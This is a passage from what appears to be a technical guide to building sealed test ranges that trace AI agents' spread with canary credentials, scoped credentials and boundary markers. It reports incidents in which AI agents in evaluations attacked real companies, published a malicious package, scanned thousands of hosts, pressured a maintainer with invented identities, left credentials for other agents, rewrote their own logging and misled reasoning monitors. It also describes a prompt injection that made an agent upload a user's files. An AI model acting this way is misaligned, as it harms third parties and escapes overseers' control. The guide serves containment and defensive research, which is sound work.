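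A better solution is to put everything the markers contact inside the range. The range's name server directs the markers' host names and the cloud provider's usual addresses to machines the researcher controls. One of these machines runs an imitation cloud service, which takes requests in Amazon's format and rejects them with the errors Amazon would return. Clients check a server's certificate before sending a request, so the machines in the range have to trust certificates the researcher issued. Some programs carry their own list of trusted issuers and must be configured separately, or they will fail before sending the key.

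It is safer for the imitation service to forward each signed request to the collector, which holds the list of marker secrets and checks the signatures. If the service checked them itself, it would need a copy of that list on a machine that agents have to be able to reach. Juels and Rivest took the same precaution when they put the honeychecker on a separate machine. The imitation service also removes Amazon's delay, because it handles each request as it arrives.

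The collector should be on a separate network that the agents' machines cannot reach. It should accept new records from the decoy services but not let them read, change or delete old ones. An agent that breaks into a decoy service could then send false alerts or stop sending real ones, but could not erase records the collector already has. The Toronto researchers' agents sometimes rewrote the code that logged their own activity, so the reporting should be kept entirely outside the agents' program.

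A decoy service that sends no alerts may have failed, so each service should also send the collector a regular signal that it is running. Trevor recommends an alert server inside the network partly because its owner can notice when it becomes unreachable.

Software for much of this already exists. Thinkst publishes the code for its Canarytokens service, and Wagh ran a copy on his own server, with domain names for the alerts and a script that copied new alerts to a log every 20 seconds. OpenCanary's *HTTP Webhook Alerts* describes decoy services that send alerts to any address the owner chooses. OpenCanary can also ignore messages that contain a given piece of text, but if that text is part of a network address, as in its example, it suppresses alerts about traffic both from and to the matching machines. A researcher who used this setting to silence one noisy scanner could also lose every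 alert about attempts to break into that scanner.

### What an alert should record

Commercial alerts are a reasonable starting point. A sample alert in Thinkst's *Generic Webhook events* includes the marker's identifier, the owner's note of where it is, the time, the source address and port, and the client software. It has no field for the experimental run, since a company's network doesn't have runs. Tracebit's canary keys for automated software builds are a closer model. Their alerts identify the job and run in which each key was issued, according to tl;dr sec's *AI-powered Honeypots, GitHub Action Canaries, Microsoft’s Agentic Security Scanner*.

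Here is an invented record for the earlier example, in which a laptop in the accounts department uses a key from the build server:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Marker identifier | M-0417 | Finds the planting record's entry for the notes file on the build server |
| Run | 12 | Separates this run from earlier ones |
| Time of use | 18 November 2026, 14:32:07.418 UTC | Puts the event in order |
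| Time received | 14:32:07.431 UTC | Reveals delays on the way to the collector |
| Source machine | accounts-laptop-03, address 10.20.4.13, port 51844 | Shows where the request came from and helps to find the process that sent it |
| Target service | Imitation cloud storage, request to list all files | Shows what the agent tried to reach |
| Session | Connection 88213, Amazon's Python client | Groups attempts made over the same connection |
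| Result | Signature valid, access refused | Confirms that the sender had the secret as well as the identifier |

Each run should have new markers, and the run number should be taken from the marker rather than the date. If an agent left over from run 11 uses an old marker during a later run, the marker will then show which run the agent came from. Agents can be left over by accident, as when the Toronto researchers tried to stop all their agents and missed one.

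A sample alert in Sekoia's *Thinkst Canary* contains three different timestamps for a single lookup, spread over about four seconds. That gap would hardly matter to a security team, but two agents can each try a key within four seconds, so the order of their attempts could be unclear. The record should label each timestamp with the event it refers to, and all the machines should synchronize to the same clock.

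A record should also keep repeated attempts separate. Thinkst groups similar events from one source into a single incident, so that someone guessing passwords doesn't cause hundreds of notifications. The incident still contains the individual attempts, which the researcher should store. Some fields, such as the name of the client software or the arguments to a tool, contain whatever the agent chose to send. Zeltser advises cleaning these fields before passing them on, which is especially important if another language model will read the alerts.

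### Hosted and self-run services

A hosted service is quick to set up and needs no maintenance. Thinkst's free service supplies a cloud key in minutes, and the key belongs to a real Amazon account, so it behaves like any other key. But the owner depends on an internet connection and on someone else's logs, and the alert data goes to another company. Hosted markers can also be easier to recognise.

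Running the service takes more work, including certificates, name servers and a good deal of checking, but it gives the researcher the full request, immediate alerts and control over every field. The technique is well established. In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) described watching for database queries and host-name lookups as well as cloud keys, and found most of these easy to set up in small numbers.

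Tracing inside a sealed range requires a self-run service, because a hosted marker cannot contact its service from there. A hosted marker placed in the range is still useful for detecting escapes, since any alert from it means that either an agent or the marker has got out.

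## Choosing where to plant the markers and how many

For tracing, each marker has to exist in only one place, and that place has to be one where agents look.

### One marker for each machine, account and time window

It helps to define a place narrowly, as one account on one machine during one period. Suppose the build server has a notes file that every user can read and a settings file that only its administrator can read, with a different canary key in each. If an agent uses the key from the settings file, that is good evidence of control over the server, though some software flaws let an outsider read any file. Use of the key from the notes file is weaker evidence, because any user could have read it.

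Changing the keys at intervals narrows down when a key was read. If a script replaces Monday's key with Tuesday's at midnight, and an agent uses Monday's key on Thursday, something read the file on Monday. A nightly backup would make this inference unreliable, because it would keep Monday's key readable all week on a second machine.

Dell's security business, SecureWorks, applied the same rule in DCEPT, a free tool that the researchers James Bettke and Joe Stewart wrote to detect the theft of domain administrators' credentials (Dark Reading, *Free 'DCEPT' Tool Entraps Attackers Stealing Admin Credentials*, 2016). When a domain administrator logs in to a workstation, Windows keeps the credential in memory. An intruder who already controls that workstation can extract the credential and gain control of every machine in the Windows network.

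DCEPT puts a fake domain administrator's password in the same memory. According to Secureworks' *DCEPT*, a small program on each workstation requests a new password from a central server at regular intervals (daily, according to Help Net Security's *Dell open sources DCEPT, a honeypot tool for detecting network intrusions*). The server generates the password and stores it with the time and the workstation's name. A third component watches login requests on their way to the domain controller, the machine that checks logins for the whole network. Each request contains a message encrypted with the password, not the password itself, so this component tries to decrypt the message with the fake passwords. If one works, its database entry identifies the workstation and period it was issued for, even if the intruder waited and then used it on a different machine.

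The fake credential was deliberately placed in memory. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How to DCEPT your Attackers*, Bettke pointed out that it sits where Windows keeps real credentials and "is not just a document that we hope you will find".

DCEPT's server adds each fake password to the database when issuing it, so no fake should exist without an entry. A researcher can get the same guarantee with one script that generates, records and plants each marker. The entry should include the marker's identifier, the run it belongs to, the machine and full path, the accounts that can read the file, and when the script planted and removed the marker.

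In DCEPT, each workstation supplies its own name when it requests a password, so the record of which machine received which password is only as reliable as a program on a machine that an intruder may control. This step is better left out of a range. The researcher owns the computer that hosts the virtual machines and can place the files from there, which leaves no planting program for agents to find or alter. The researcher should also add the markers after creating the machines, because builders of ranges often make several laptops by copying one disk image, and a marker already on that image would appear on every copy.

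A range the size of the Toronto worm network, with 33 machines and seven-day runs, would need a manageable 462 markers (33 × 2 × 7) if each machine had two accounts and each account got a new key every day.

### Beside the agent's path or on it

Unique markers are useless if agents never pick them up. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested agents against a mock web service that released invented records to anyone with a valid key. The service had one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that displayed the real key.

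In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside this leak. One was a backup file containing a canary key, and another was an outdated internal interface that two of the service's public files mentioned. In an "adaptive" version, the interface answered requests with links to more and more pages. The agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough for a local computer. It never requested a decoy in either version. With both, it read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute.

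In a third session, without decoys, the agent failed. It found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until its three minutes ran out, which Ghifiardi attributes to the model's limited ability. Each setup was run only once. The two sessions with decoys shared a random seed, and the agent never touched the interface that differed between them, so they amount to little more than one observation. They show that an agent can ignore every decoy when a real weakness is within reach, but not how often this happens.

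In the second study, Ghifiardi moved the marker to the leak and compared three versions of the debugging page. An agent running on a 4-billion-parameter model attacked each version 20 times, with a fresh target every time and a limit of eight requests. Any client that used the canary key lost access for 15 minutes.

| Debugging page | Agent exported the records | Service revoked the agent's access |
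|---|---|---|
| Displays the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Displays a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The three sessions in each trial used the same task and random seed, so Ghifiardi could compare them in pairs. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction between the page with the real key and the page with the canary key. If the page made no difference, the chance of this result would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. No pair differed between the error page and the canary page. Removing the leak was enough to stop the theft, and the canary key added only the ability to identify the client and cut it off.

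For a researcher tracing agents, 19 alerts in 20 sessions is a high rate for a single marker, though a company trying to prevent theft might find the result disappointing. The rate would probably have been lower if the task had not told the agent which pages to explore and where to send the export request. The two studies used different models and tasks, so placement alone may not explain why one agent ignored the canary key and the other used it.

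In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the canary key, presented a credential that the service didn't recognise, and spent its last turns requesting a page that didn't exist. A tracing experiment would miss this step. If the collector also stores unrecognised credentials, the researcher can at least check whether the agent miscopied the marker.

These results come from one mock service with one weakness and two small models, the second with its reasoning mode off. With only 20 sessions, the zeros are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. Ghifiardi's other two studies deal mainly with the response to an alert.

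Tests of other agents offer some support for the finding that decoys beside a real weakness are easy to miss. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested eight publicly available attack agents on a system with a real database flaw and a separate decoy. The decoy reduced the share of successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

A canary key grants no access, so replacing a leaked credential with one also closes that route to the agent. Leaving a working credential in the same file as the canary keeps the route open, but the agent may use only the working one.

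It is safer to plant markers across the whole range than to rely on a predicted route. Whoever builds a range chooses most of its weaknesses, but agents may find others. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read the source code of web applications and list up to ten likely points of attack in each. The list included the part with the known flaw in only 22 of 39 cases, even though the model may have known some of the flaws from its training data.

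Another option is to lead agents towards a marker. Thinkst uses the word "breadcrumb" for a file that points to a decoy, such as a note in a shared folder describing an internal service. If breadcrumbs on several machines point to the same decoy, each should give a different address or login. Otherwise a visit to the decoy won't show which note the agent read.

Research on company networks tends to assume that the number of decoys is limited. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) represents a network as a graph of possible moves and looks for where to place a fixed number of honeypots to intercept the most routes to the domain administrator's account. The problem is NP-hard, so finding the exact answer can take too long on a large network. If an attacker recognises every honeypot, the defender has to cut off all the routes.

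Bottlenecks are good places to detect agents with few decoys, because many routes pass through them, but they are poor places to trace an agent's route. If every laptop reaches the directory server through the file server, a marker on the file server can catch agents from any laptop but won't show which laptop they came from. Markers take little effort to plant in a simulated network, so the researcher can put some on every machine and then decide how many each one needs.

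### How many markers each machine needs

Suppose a machine holds 12 credentials, 2 of them fake, and an agent picks 4 at random and tries them. There are C(12,4) = 495 ways to choose 4 credentials from 12, and C(10,4) = 210 of these avoid both fakes. The chance of an alert is

1 − C(10,4)/C(12,4) = 1 − 210/495 = 57.6%.

Now suppose that agents pass through three such machines and choose independently on each. The chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.424³, or 92.4%. But the chance of a marker alert from every machine, and so for every step of the path, is only 0.576³, or 19.1%.

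| Fakes among 12 credentials | Alert on one machine | Alert on at least one of three | Alert on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 70.4% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 92.4% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 85.9% | 99.7% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 97.0% | over 99.9% | 91.2% |

Detecting spread takes far fewer markers than tracing it, because one alert anywhere is enough to detect it, while a complete trace needs an alert from every machine on the path. Two fake credentials per machine give a better than 90% chance of detecting spread. A similar chance of tracing the whole path takes six per machine, which is half of all the credentials on each one.

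The difference grows with the length of the path. The Toronto experiment averaged about five generations. On a path of five machines with two fakes each, the chance of at least one alert is 98.6%, and the chance of an alert from all five machines is 6.3%. With four fakes on each machine, the chance of an alert from all five rises to 46.7%.

These figures keep the total at 12 credentials per machine, so each extra fake replaces a working one. If the researcher instead adds two fakes to each machine's original 12 credentials, 4 of the 14 are fake, and the chance of an alert on all three machines is 49.3% rather than 63.3%. Agents may also behave differently in a network where half the credentials fail, which limits how many markers the researcher can usefully add.

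### When agents don't choose at random

The result depends heavily on how many credentials the agent tries. Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for an intruder who takes only one. With *m* real credentials, *k* fakes and a probability β that the detector misses a fake, the chance of an alert is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

For 10 real credentials, 2 fakes and a β of 1%, roughly the value they measured in a small test, this comes to 16.5%. An agent that stops at its first successful login will often try only one credential, because 10 of the 12 work, while one that tries all 12 will use a fake on every machine. Nobody can reliably guess how many credentials an agent will try, so a researcher should count the attempts in the transcripts of a few trial runs before deciding how many markers to plant.

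Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption and warn that the chance of an alert can collapse if something reveals which credential is real. In a range, a settings file that a running program depends on could reveal this. An agent that reads the file has good reason to try the password in it first and may never need another.

What agents read can matter more than the number of fakes. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested planting a false security report that described real targets as canaries. Across four models, the number of runs in which agents reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets untouched.

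Agents also respond differently to markers. Roh and colleagues planted fake secrets in web applications and recorded what two attackers reported at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders have used, ran on a DeepSeek model and reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Both had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but they used different tools and the researchers captured their answers differently, so the models may not account for the whole gap. Capable models don't always avoid markers. In 951 runs by Tracebit, 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator access had touched a marker before their first critical action.

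Fakes can also attract more attention than their number would suggest. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. Fake requests made up 20% of the list and let the experimenters detect all of the improper referrals. A student who referred one customer at random would have had only a 20% chance of picking a fake, but the fakes offered large commissions and a student could refer several customers.

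In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) had volunteers search someone else's computer, which held 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoy files. The study found that well-placed decoys exposed every intruder within ten minutes. A single touch counted as success in both this experiment and the one with the bankers, so neither measured how many markers it takes to trace a path.

The assumption that choices on different machines are independent is doubtful too. The same agent, or copies of it with the same model and notes, may visit all three, and an agent that distrusts one canary credential may distrust the others. In the extreme case, where it uses a fake on either every machine or none, the researcher gets all three alerts 57.6% of the time, three times as often as with independent choices, but misses the spread entirely 42.4% of the time, up from 7.6%.

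### Making markers fit their surroundings

The random-choice calculation works best when a marker's name, format and location don't set it apart from the working credentials nearby. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a program that tries to achieve this by building decoys from a profile of the organisation, including its internet domain, services, databases, cloud region and teams.

For an invented payments company called Payflow, PHANTOM combines the company's short name with one of its services to make a cloud key username such as "payflow_payments_api_deploy". It also adds the region where the company keeps its servers. A template-based generator might give the key a generic administrator's name instead. PHANTOM tailors the other names in a decoy in the same way, including those of databases and code repositories. It follows fixed rules and doesn't call a language model, so it can run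 inside a sealed range.

Weinberg generated 32 decoys with PHANTOM and 32 from templates, covering eight types of credential and four invented organisations. Each decoy received a believability score from 0 to 1, with correct format and realistic statistical patterns weighted at 20% each, and fit with the organisation and human acceptance at 30% each. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and the template decoys 0.576. PHANTOM and the templates scored similarly on format (0.876 and 0.842), but PHANTOM scored higher on fit with the organisation (0.705 and 0.396). Weinberg reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%.

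No people judged the decoys, however. "Human acceptance" is a formula that gives more than half its weight to fit with the organisation, and a decoy counts as fooling a human reviewer if its overall believability reaches 0.65. The score for fit rises when a decoy contains the organisation's own terms, which PHANTOM inserts. Of Weinberg's three simulated scanners, one measures how random the credential values look, and the other two favour decoys that contain those terms or avoid generic ones. The average detection probability across the three scanners was 13% for PHANTOM's decoys and 39% for the templates.

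These results confirm that PHANTOM works as Weinberg designed it to, but they do not show that an intruder would be more likely to use its decoys, and Weinberg did not test any AI agents. The scoring can also miss obvious mistakes. PHANTOM's published algorithm gives Amazon key identifiers the wrong length, and the format check tests for the same wrong length, so the error does not lower the score.

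Matching markers to their surroundings is still sensible, and it is easier in a range than in a company because the range's builder invented the organisation and already has a list of its names. Issuing real keys without permissions avoids mistakes in format. The usernames must be unique but look ordinary, so the researcher can name each marker after a job its machine might plausibly do. For example, the build server could hold a key for a deployment account, and the accounts laptop could hold a key for an account that exports invoices, both named in the same style as the working accounts around them.

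## Limiting working credentials to the simulated network

Canary credentials don't grant access to anything, so a researcher who wants to study how agents use credentials to spread also has to plant some that work. This creates two risks. Someone might use one of the working credentials on a real system, and an agent that can log in to other machines might eventually reach one outside the simulated network. Restricting where, when and for what a credential works reduces the first risk but does little about the second.

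### Restrictions on a scoped credential

The most important restriction is to issue the range's credentials from its own identity server, with its own signing key. A service accepts a signed token or certificate because it trusts the key that signed it, so no real service will accept what the range's server issues. Using the laboratory's normal login system instead is risky, because the same issuer would then serve both the range and real services, and only the settings would keep them apart. Researchers also shouldn't make their own laptops trust the range's certificates, because an agent that stole the signing key could then impersonate any website to those laptops.

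A password has no issuer in this sense and works wherever someone has set the same one. A script should therefore generate long random passwords for the range, and nobody should copy in a password or SSH key from a real machine. If the range includes deliberately weak passwords, only a sealed network can keep agents from using them on real devices, because a factory-default password on a simulated camera also works on real cameras that still have it.

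A credential should also specify its audience, meaning the service it is for. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login tokens, have an audience field, and a service must reject a token if that field lists only other services. Without this check, an agent that took over the web server could collect the tokens other machines send to it and use them on the file server. The field has no effect if a service's software doesn't check it.

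Choosing how long a credential lasts is harder in a range than in a company, which might let tokens expire after an hour. An agent may read a token on Monday and not need it until Thursday, and an expired token would cut short the path the researcher wants to observe. A reasonable compromise is a credential that lasts as long as the run. Expiry also depends on the clock of the machine that checks it. A virtual machine restored from a saved copy may briefly have the wrong time and accept an expired token.

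The range's services can refuse logins from addresses outside the range. This protects the range from someone who finds a credential in a published transcript, but it doesn't stop an agent from trying the credential elsewhere. Tying each credential to one machine, as a company might, would make the credentials useless for tracing how an agent spreads, because the agent could never use a stolen one from another machine.

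Least privilege means giving a credential only the permissions its job requires. Limiting permissions this way makes the results easier to interpret. If every login gave administrator rights, the researcher couldn't distinguish finding a password from gaining full control.

The same principle applies to any connection the range needs to the outside, such as one to a company's model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a failure of this kind in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that ran Claude in a virtual machine. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's API was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy that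 accepts only the token issued to that virtual machine. A range needs a similar rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also advises evaluators to keep API keys outside the test environment, which a researcher can do with an external proxy that adds the key to each request.

The names used in the range matter because an agent sends a credential to whatever machine a name leads to. Reserved endings include .test and .example, which nobody can register, and .internal, which is for private networks. Some address blocks are reserved for documentation, and routers on the public internet should not carry traffic to them. A request that leaks out of the range to one of these names or addresses should therefore reach nobody. However, .test suggests a simulation, which may change how an agent behaves. A researcher who wants an ordinary name can register one and keep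 the registration for as long as the range exists.

After the run, the researcher should revoke every credential. Deleting the accounts may not be enough, because many services verify a token's signature locally without checking with the identity server that the token is still valid. If each run has its own signing key, the researcher can remove that key from every service's list of trusted issuers, and all the run's tokens and certificates stop working. Passwords need a separate reset, or a leftover agent can keep using them, as one did in the Toronto experiment. Restoring a saved copy of a machine brings back its old passwords, so the researcher should deal with those copies too.

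The table shows an invented credential with all of these restrictions. It is an SSH certificate, which lets the holder of a particular private key log in to a particular account. The researcher has placed the certificate and the key on the build server.

| Restriction | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Run 12's signing key, which only machines in the range trust | A real server accepting the certificate |
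| Audience | A login name that only the file server accepts | Use on the mail server or directory server |
| Permissions | The "releases" account, without administrator rights | Control of the whole file server from this login alone |
| Lifetime | 18 to 25 November 2026 | Use after the seven-day run |
| Source address | 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255 | Use against the range from outside it |
| Server name in the settings file | files.harbourline.test | A login attempt at a real company's server |
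| Serial number | 1201, issued only to the build server | Confusion with another machine's certificate |
| Revocation | All services stop trusting run 12's key | Use by a leftover agent in run 13 |

### Tracing with credentials that work

The serial number also makes the certificate useful for tracing. For example, the build server, the web server and the accounts laptop might all need the "releases" account on the file server. If they shared one password, a login wouldn't show which machine it was taken from. If they instead have their own certificates, numbered 1201, 1202 and 1203 respectively, the file server's log can show which one was used, because OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, records the serial number at login. If the accounts laptop logs in with certificate 1201, that certificate came from the build server. A canary key would also show this, but the certificate lets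 the agent in, so the experiment can continue.

This method doesn't deceive the agent, because the certificate is what it appears to be. It also makes a complete trace more likely. In the earlier calculation, with two fakes among the 12 credentials on each machine, all three machines produced an alert only 19.1% of the time. If all 12 are working credentials issued only to the machine that holds them, any that the agent uses will identify that machine.

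The disadvantage of working credentials is that they also have legitimate uses. If a login with certificate 1201 comes from the build server itself, the cause could be a routine job or an agent that controls the server. This is a serious gap, because an agent's easiest move is often to use a machine's own credentials from that machine. The researcher can narrow the gap by scheduling routine jobs at fixed times. If the build server copies its files only at 2 a.m., a login at 2:32 p.m. is suspicious. An agent that altered the 2 a.m. job would still escape notice, so the researcher also needs a record of which process made each connection.

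Separate credentials can also remove the weakness a researcher wants to study, such as password reuse. A variation on honeywords would solve this. The range's identity server could store several passwords for one account, as Juels and Rivest proposed, but accept all of them. Each machine would hold a different one, so the password an agent used would identify the machine that password came from. An agent that found two of them might notice that they differ, though both would work.

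### How agents reached real systems in 2026

Scoped credentials would have prevented very little of the damage when several test environments failed in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents that the company found in 141,006 runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses models' security risks. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

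In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check invented names but missed this domain, which was not widely known. The instructions gave the agent the simulated target's internal addresses, but in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching that target, found the real company online and attacked it. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked a real site after a name collision in an Irregular test, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

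A reserved domain name would probably have prevented these attacks, and a sealed network certainly would have. Limiting the range's credentials to the simulated network would have made no difference, because the agents found credentials on the real systems.

In another test, a document told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude stole credentials from one of these, a security company's scanner, and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. If the evaluators had registered the package name first, Claude could not have used it. Researchers should therefore check or reserve every name in the simulated network that a stranger could register, such as package and code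 repository names.

The third incident involved an unreleased research model. When it couldn't reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials from an exposed debugging page. Blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped such a broad search, but reserving names would not have.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first review had missed. It happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

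In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it thought Claude had also been reckless in pursuing its task and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often if there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

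The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

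The most important finding for research on spread is that agents left material for other agents. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left there, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Resetting a range does not remove anything from GitHub, so runs that a researcher treats as independent may not be. An agent could start with another agent's credentials, and the range's records might not show where they came from.

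Scoping or revoking the range's credentials would not have affected accounts and tokens on GitHub. A list of approved download sites might not have helped either, because GitHub is an obvious site to include. The Cowork failure shows that approving a destination also approves everything an agent can do there. A proxy that permits downloads but blocks logins, uploads and new accounts would have been more useful. Copying the necessary tools into the range beforehand is even simpler. AISI now plans finer network controls for its ranges and requires a specific justification for internet access.

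Clearer instructions might also have helped. AISI's prompt identified the networks agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that agents have no access may be wrong.

Some models follow such boundaries more reliably than others, and newer models are not always better at it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. It often continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI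 models did.

### Boundary markers

A boundary marker is one whose use shows that an agent has reached beyond the range. An example is a canary key from a real Amazon account, planted on a machine in the range. Attempts to use the key there should reach only the imitation cloud service. If the alert comes from Amazon's log instead, the range has a route to the internet, and the source address in the log may help the researcher find it.

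The researcher can also register the fictional company's domain and point it, on the public internet, to a server that only records visits. An agent that escapes and looks for the company will reach the researcher's server instead of a stranger's. In the Irregular test, this could have produced an alert instead of an attack on a real company. Automated scanners visit most domains, so the range's documents should include a unique web address on that domain, and the researcher should treat only visits to that address as evidence of an escape.

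A boundary marker raises an alert when a request arrives, regardless of what the agent has written about it. This is an advantage over monitors that read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

An alert can also mean that the marker left the range without the agent. Anthropic describes a related problem from a security exercise. Staff shared a working malicious prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. Staff then added a unique string to the thread to show whether any agent picked up the text. Transcripts from a range can spread in the same way, so each run should have its own boundary markers, and the researcher should record when anyone shares a transcript that contains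 them.

Boundary markers would have missed much of what happened in 2026, because an agent doesn't need a credential from the range to scan thousands of real machines. In AISI's test, the researchers had allowed internet access, so connecting to the internet was not suspicious by itself. They discovered the problem when security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A canary GitHub token in that range would have raised an alert only if an agent had tried to use it.

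Any alert also comes after the agent has got out. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* that detection after the fact will not be enough. The malicious Python package reached 15 systems in about an hour. Boundary markers are therefore best used to reveal that a barrier has failed, and the barrier needs to be checked before agents start.

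### Checking the range before each run

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet. They would probably have found out if they had tried to open a public web page from those machines. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation.

To check the credentials, the researcher runs a script on a computer outside the range. It tries every working credential on the range's services and on the laboratory's real ones, including its login server, code storage and cloud accounts. Every attempt should fail. If a real service accepts a credential, someone may have copied a real password into the range or created the credential with the laboratory's normal issuer. The script should never try credentials on other people's systems.

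To check the network, the researcher runs a second script on every machine in the range, with administrator rights because agents may gain them. The script tries to reach the internet by domain name and by IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, since a firewall may block only one. It also tries the laboratory's internal network, the computer that hosts the virtual machines, and any proxy or DNS server that might forward traffic. Only the connection to the model should succeed, and only with the experiment's own key. The researcher should test the script before relying on it, by deliberately opening one route and confirming that the script finds it.

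A script tests only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic therefore recommends asking the model itself to look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model should be instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run without internet access and under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox.

The researcher should also look up every invented name again before each run. Irregular points out that people keep registering new domains, so a name that was free when the engineers built the range may since have been taken. Real names inside the range are also a concern. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

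Finally, the researcher should confirm that agents can complete the task within the range. In two of the first three Anthropic incidents, Claude turned to real systems after failing to reach its simulated target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended scope to succeed, but AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

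These checks are needed even if a few trial runs pass without incident. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one incident in 100 independent trial runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. With 1,000 runs, the chance is still less than 10%, whereas a direct test of the network could find the open connection in seconds.

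## Testing the markers before relying on them

A broken marker produces no alert, and neither does a marker that no agent has used, so the researcher needs to test the markers first. The easiest test is a script that uses every marker and checks that each alert arrives. Next, the researcher gives an ordinary agent a harmless task in the range to see whether it sets off any markers by accident. The agents under study then attack a range with no markers, which gives a baseline for judging whether markers change how they spread. After that, the researcher can start repeated runs with the markers in place, each in a fresh copy of the range.

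### Setting off every marker

The researcher first saves a copy of every machine, then runs a script that checks each entry in the planting record. The script reads the marker from the file where it should be and uses it as an agent would, with the ordinary client for that service. Because it reads the marker from the file rather than the record, the script also catches markers that are in the wrong folder or missing a character.

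The script should then try the marker from other machines, since a firewall rule might let the build server reach the imitation cloud service but block the accounts laptop. A range the size of the Toronto network, with 33 machines and two accounts on each, has 66 markers in place at a time. Trying every marker from every machine takes 2,178 attempts, or about 36 minutes at one per second. If the researcher replaces markers every night, the script should trigger a replacement and then test both the old and new markers, because an agent may pick up a key on Monday and not use it until Thursday.

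The researcher compares the script's list of attempts with the collector's records. This can reveal missing alerts, duplicate alerts, and alerts with the wrong run number or the wrong source machine (perhaps because a proxy forwarded the request).

The collector should also reject forged or repeated alerts, because they could add a move to the trace that never happened. Ghifiardi ran 14 control checks on a cloud version of the mock web service, including attempts to fool the alert system. The service rejected a forged alert from the attacker's machine, an alert with an invalid signature, and a valid alert sent a second time. Ghifiardi also ran a multi-agent attack with a fixed script in place of a language model, which rules out the model as the cause of any failure in that run.

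After the test, the researcher restores the machines to their saved state, so that agents won't find the test logins in log files or command histories. The restored machines have the same markers that the script tested. The script is worth running again at the end of each experiment, before anything is shut down. If a marker worked both before and after the experiment but triggered no alert during it, probably nobody used it.

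### An ordinary agent with a harmless task

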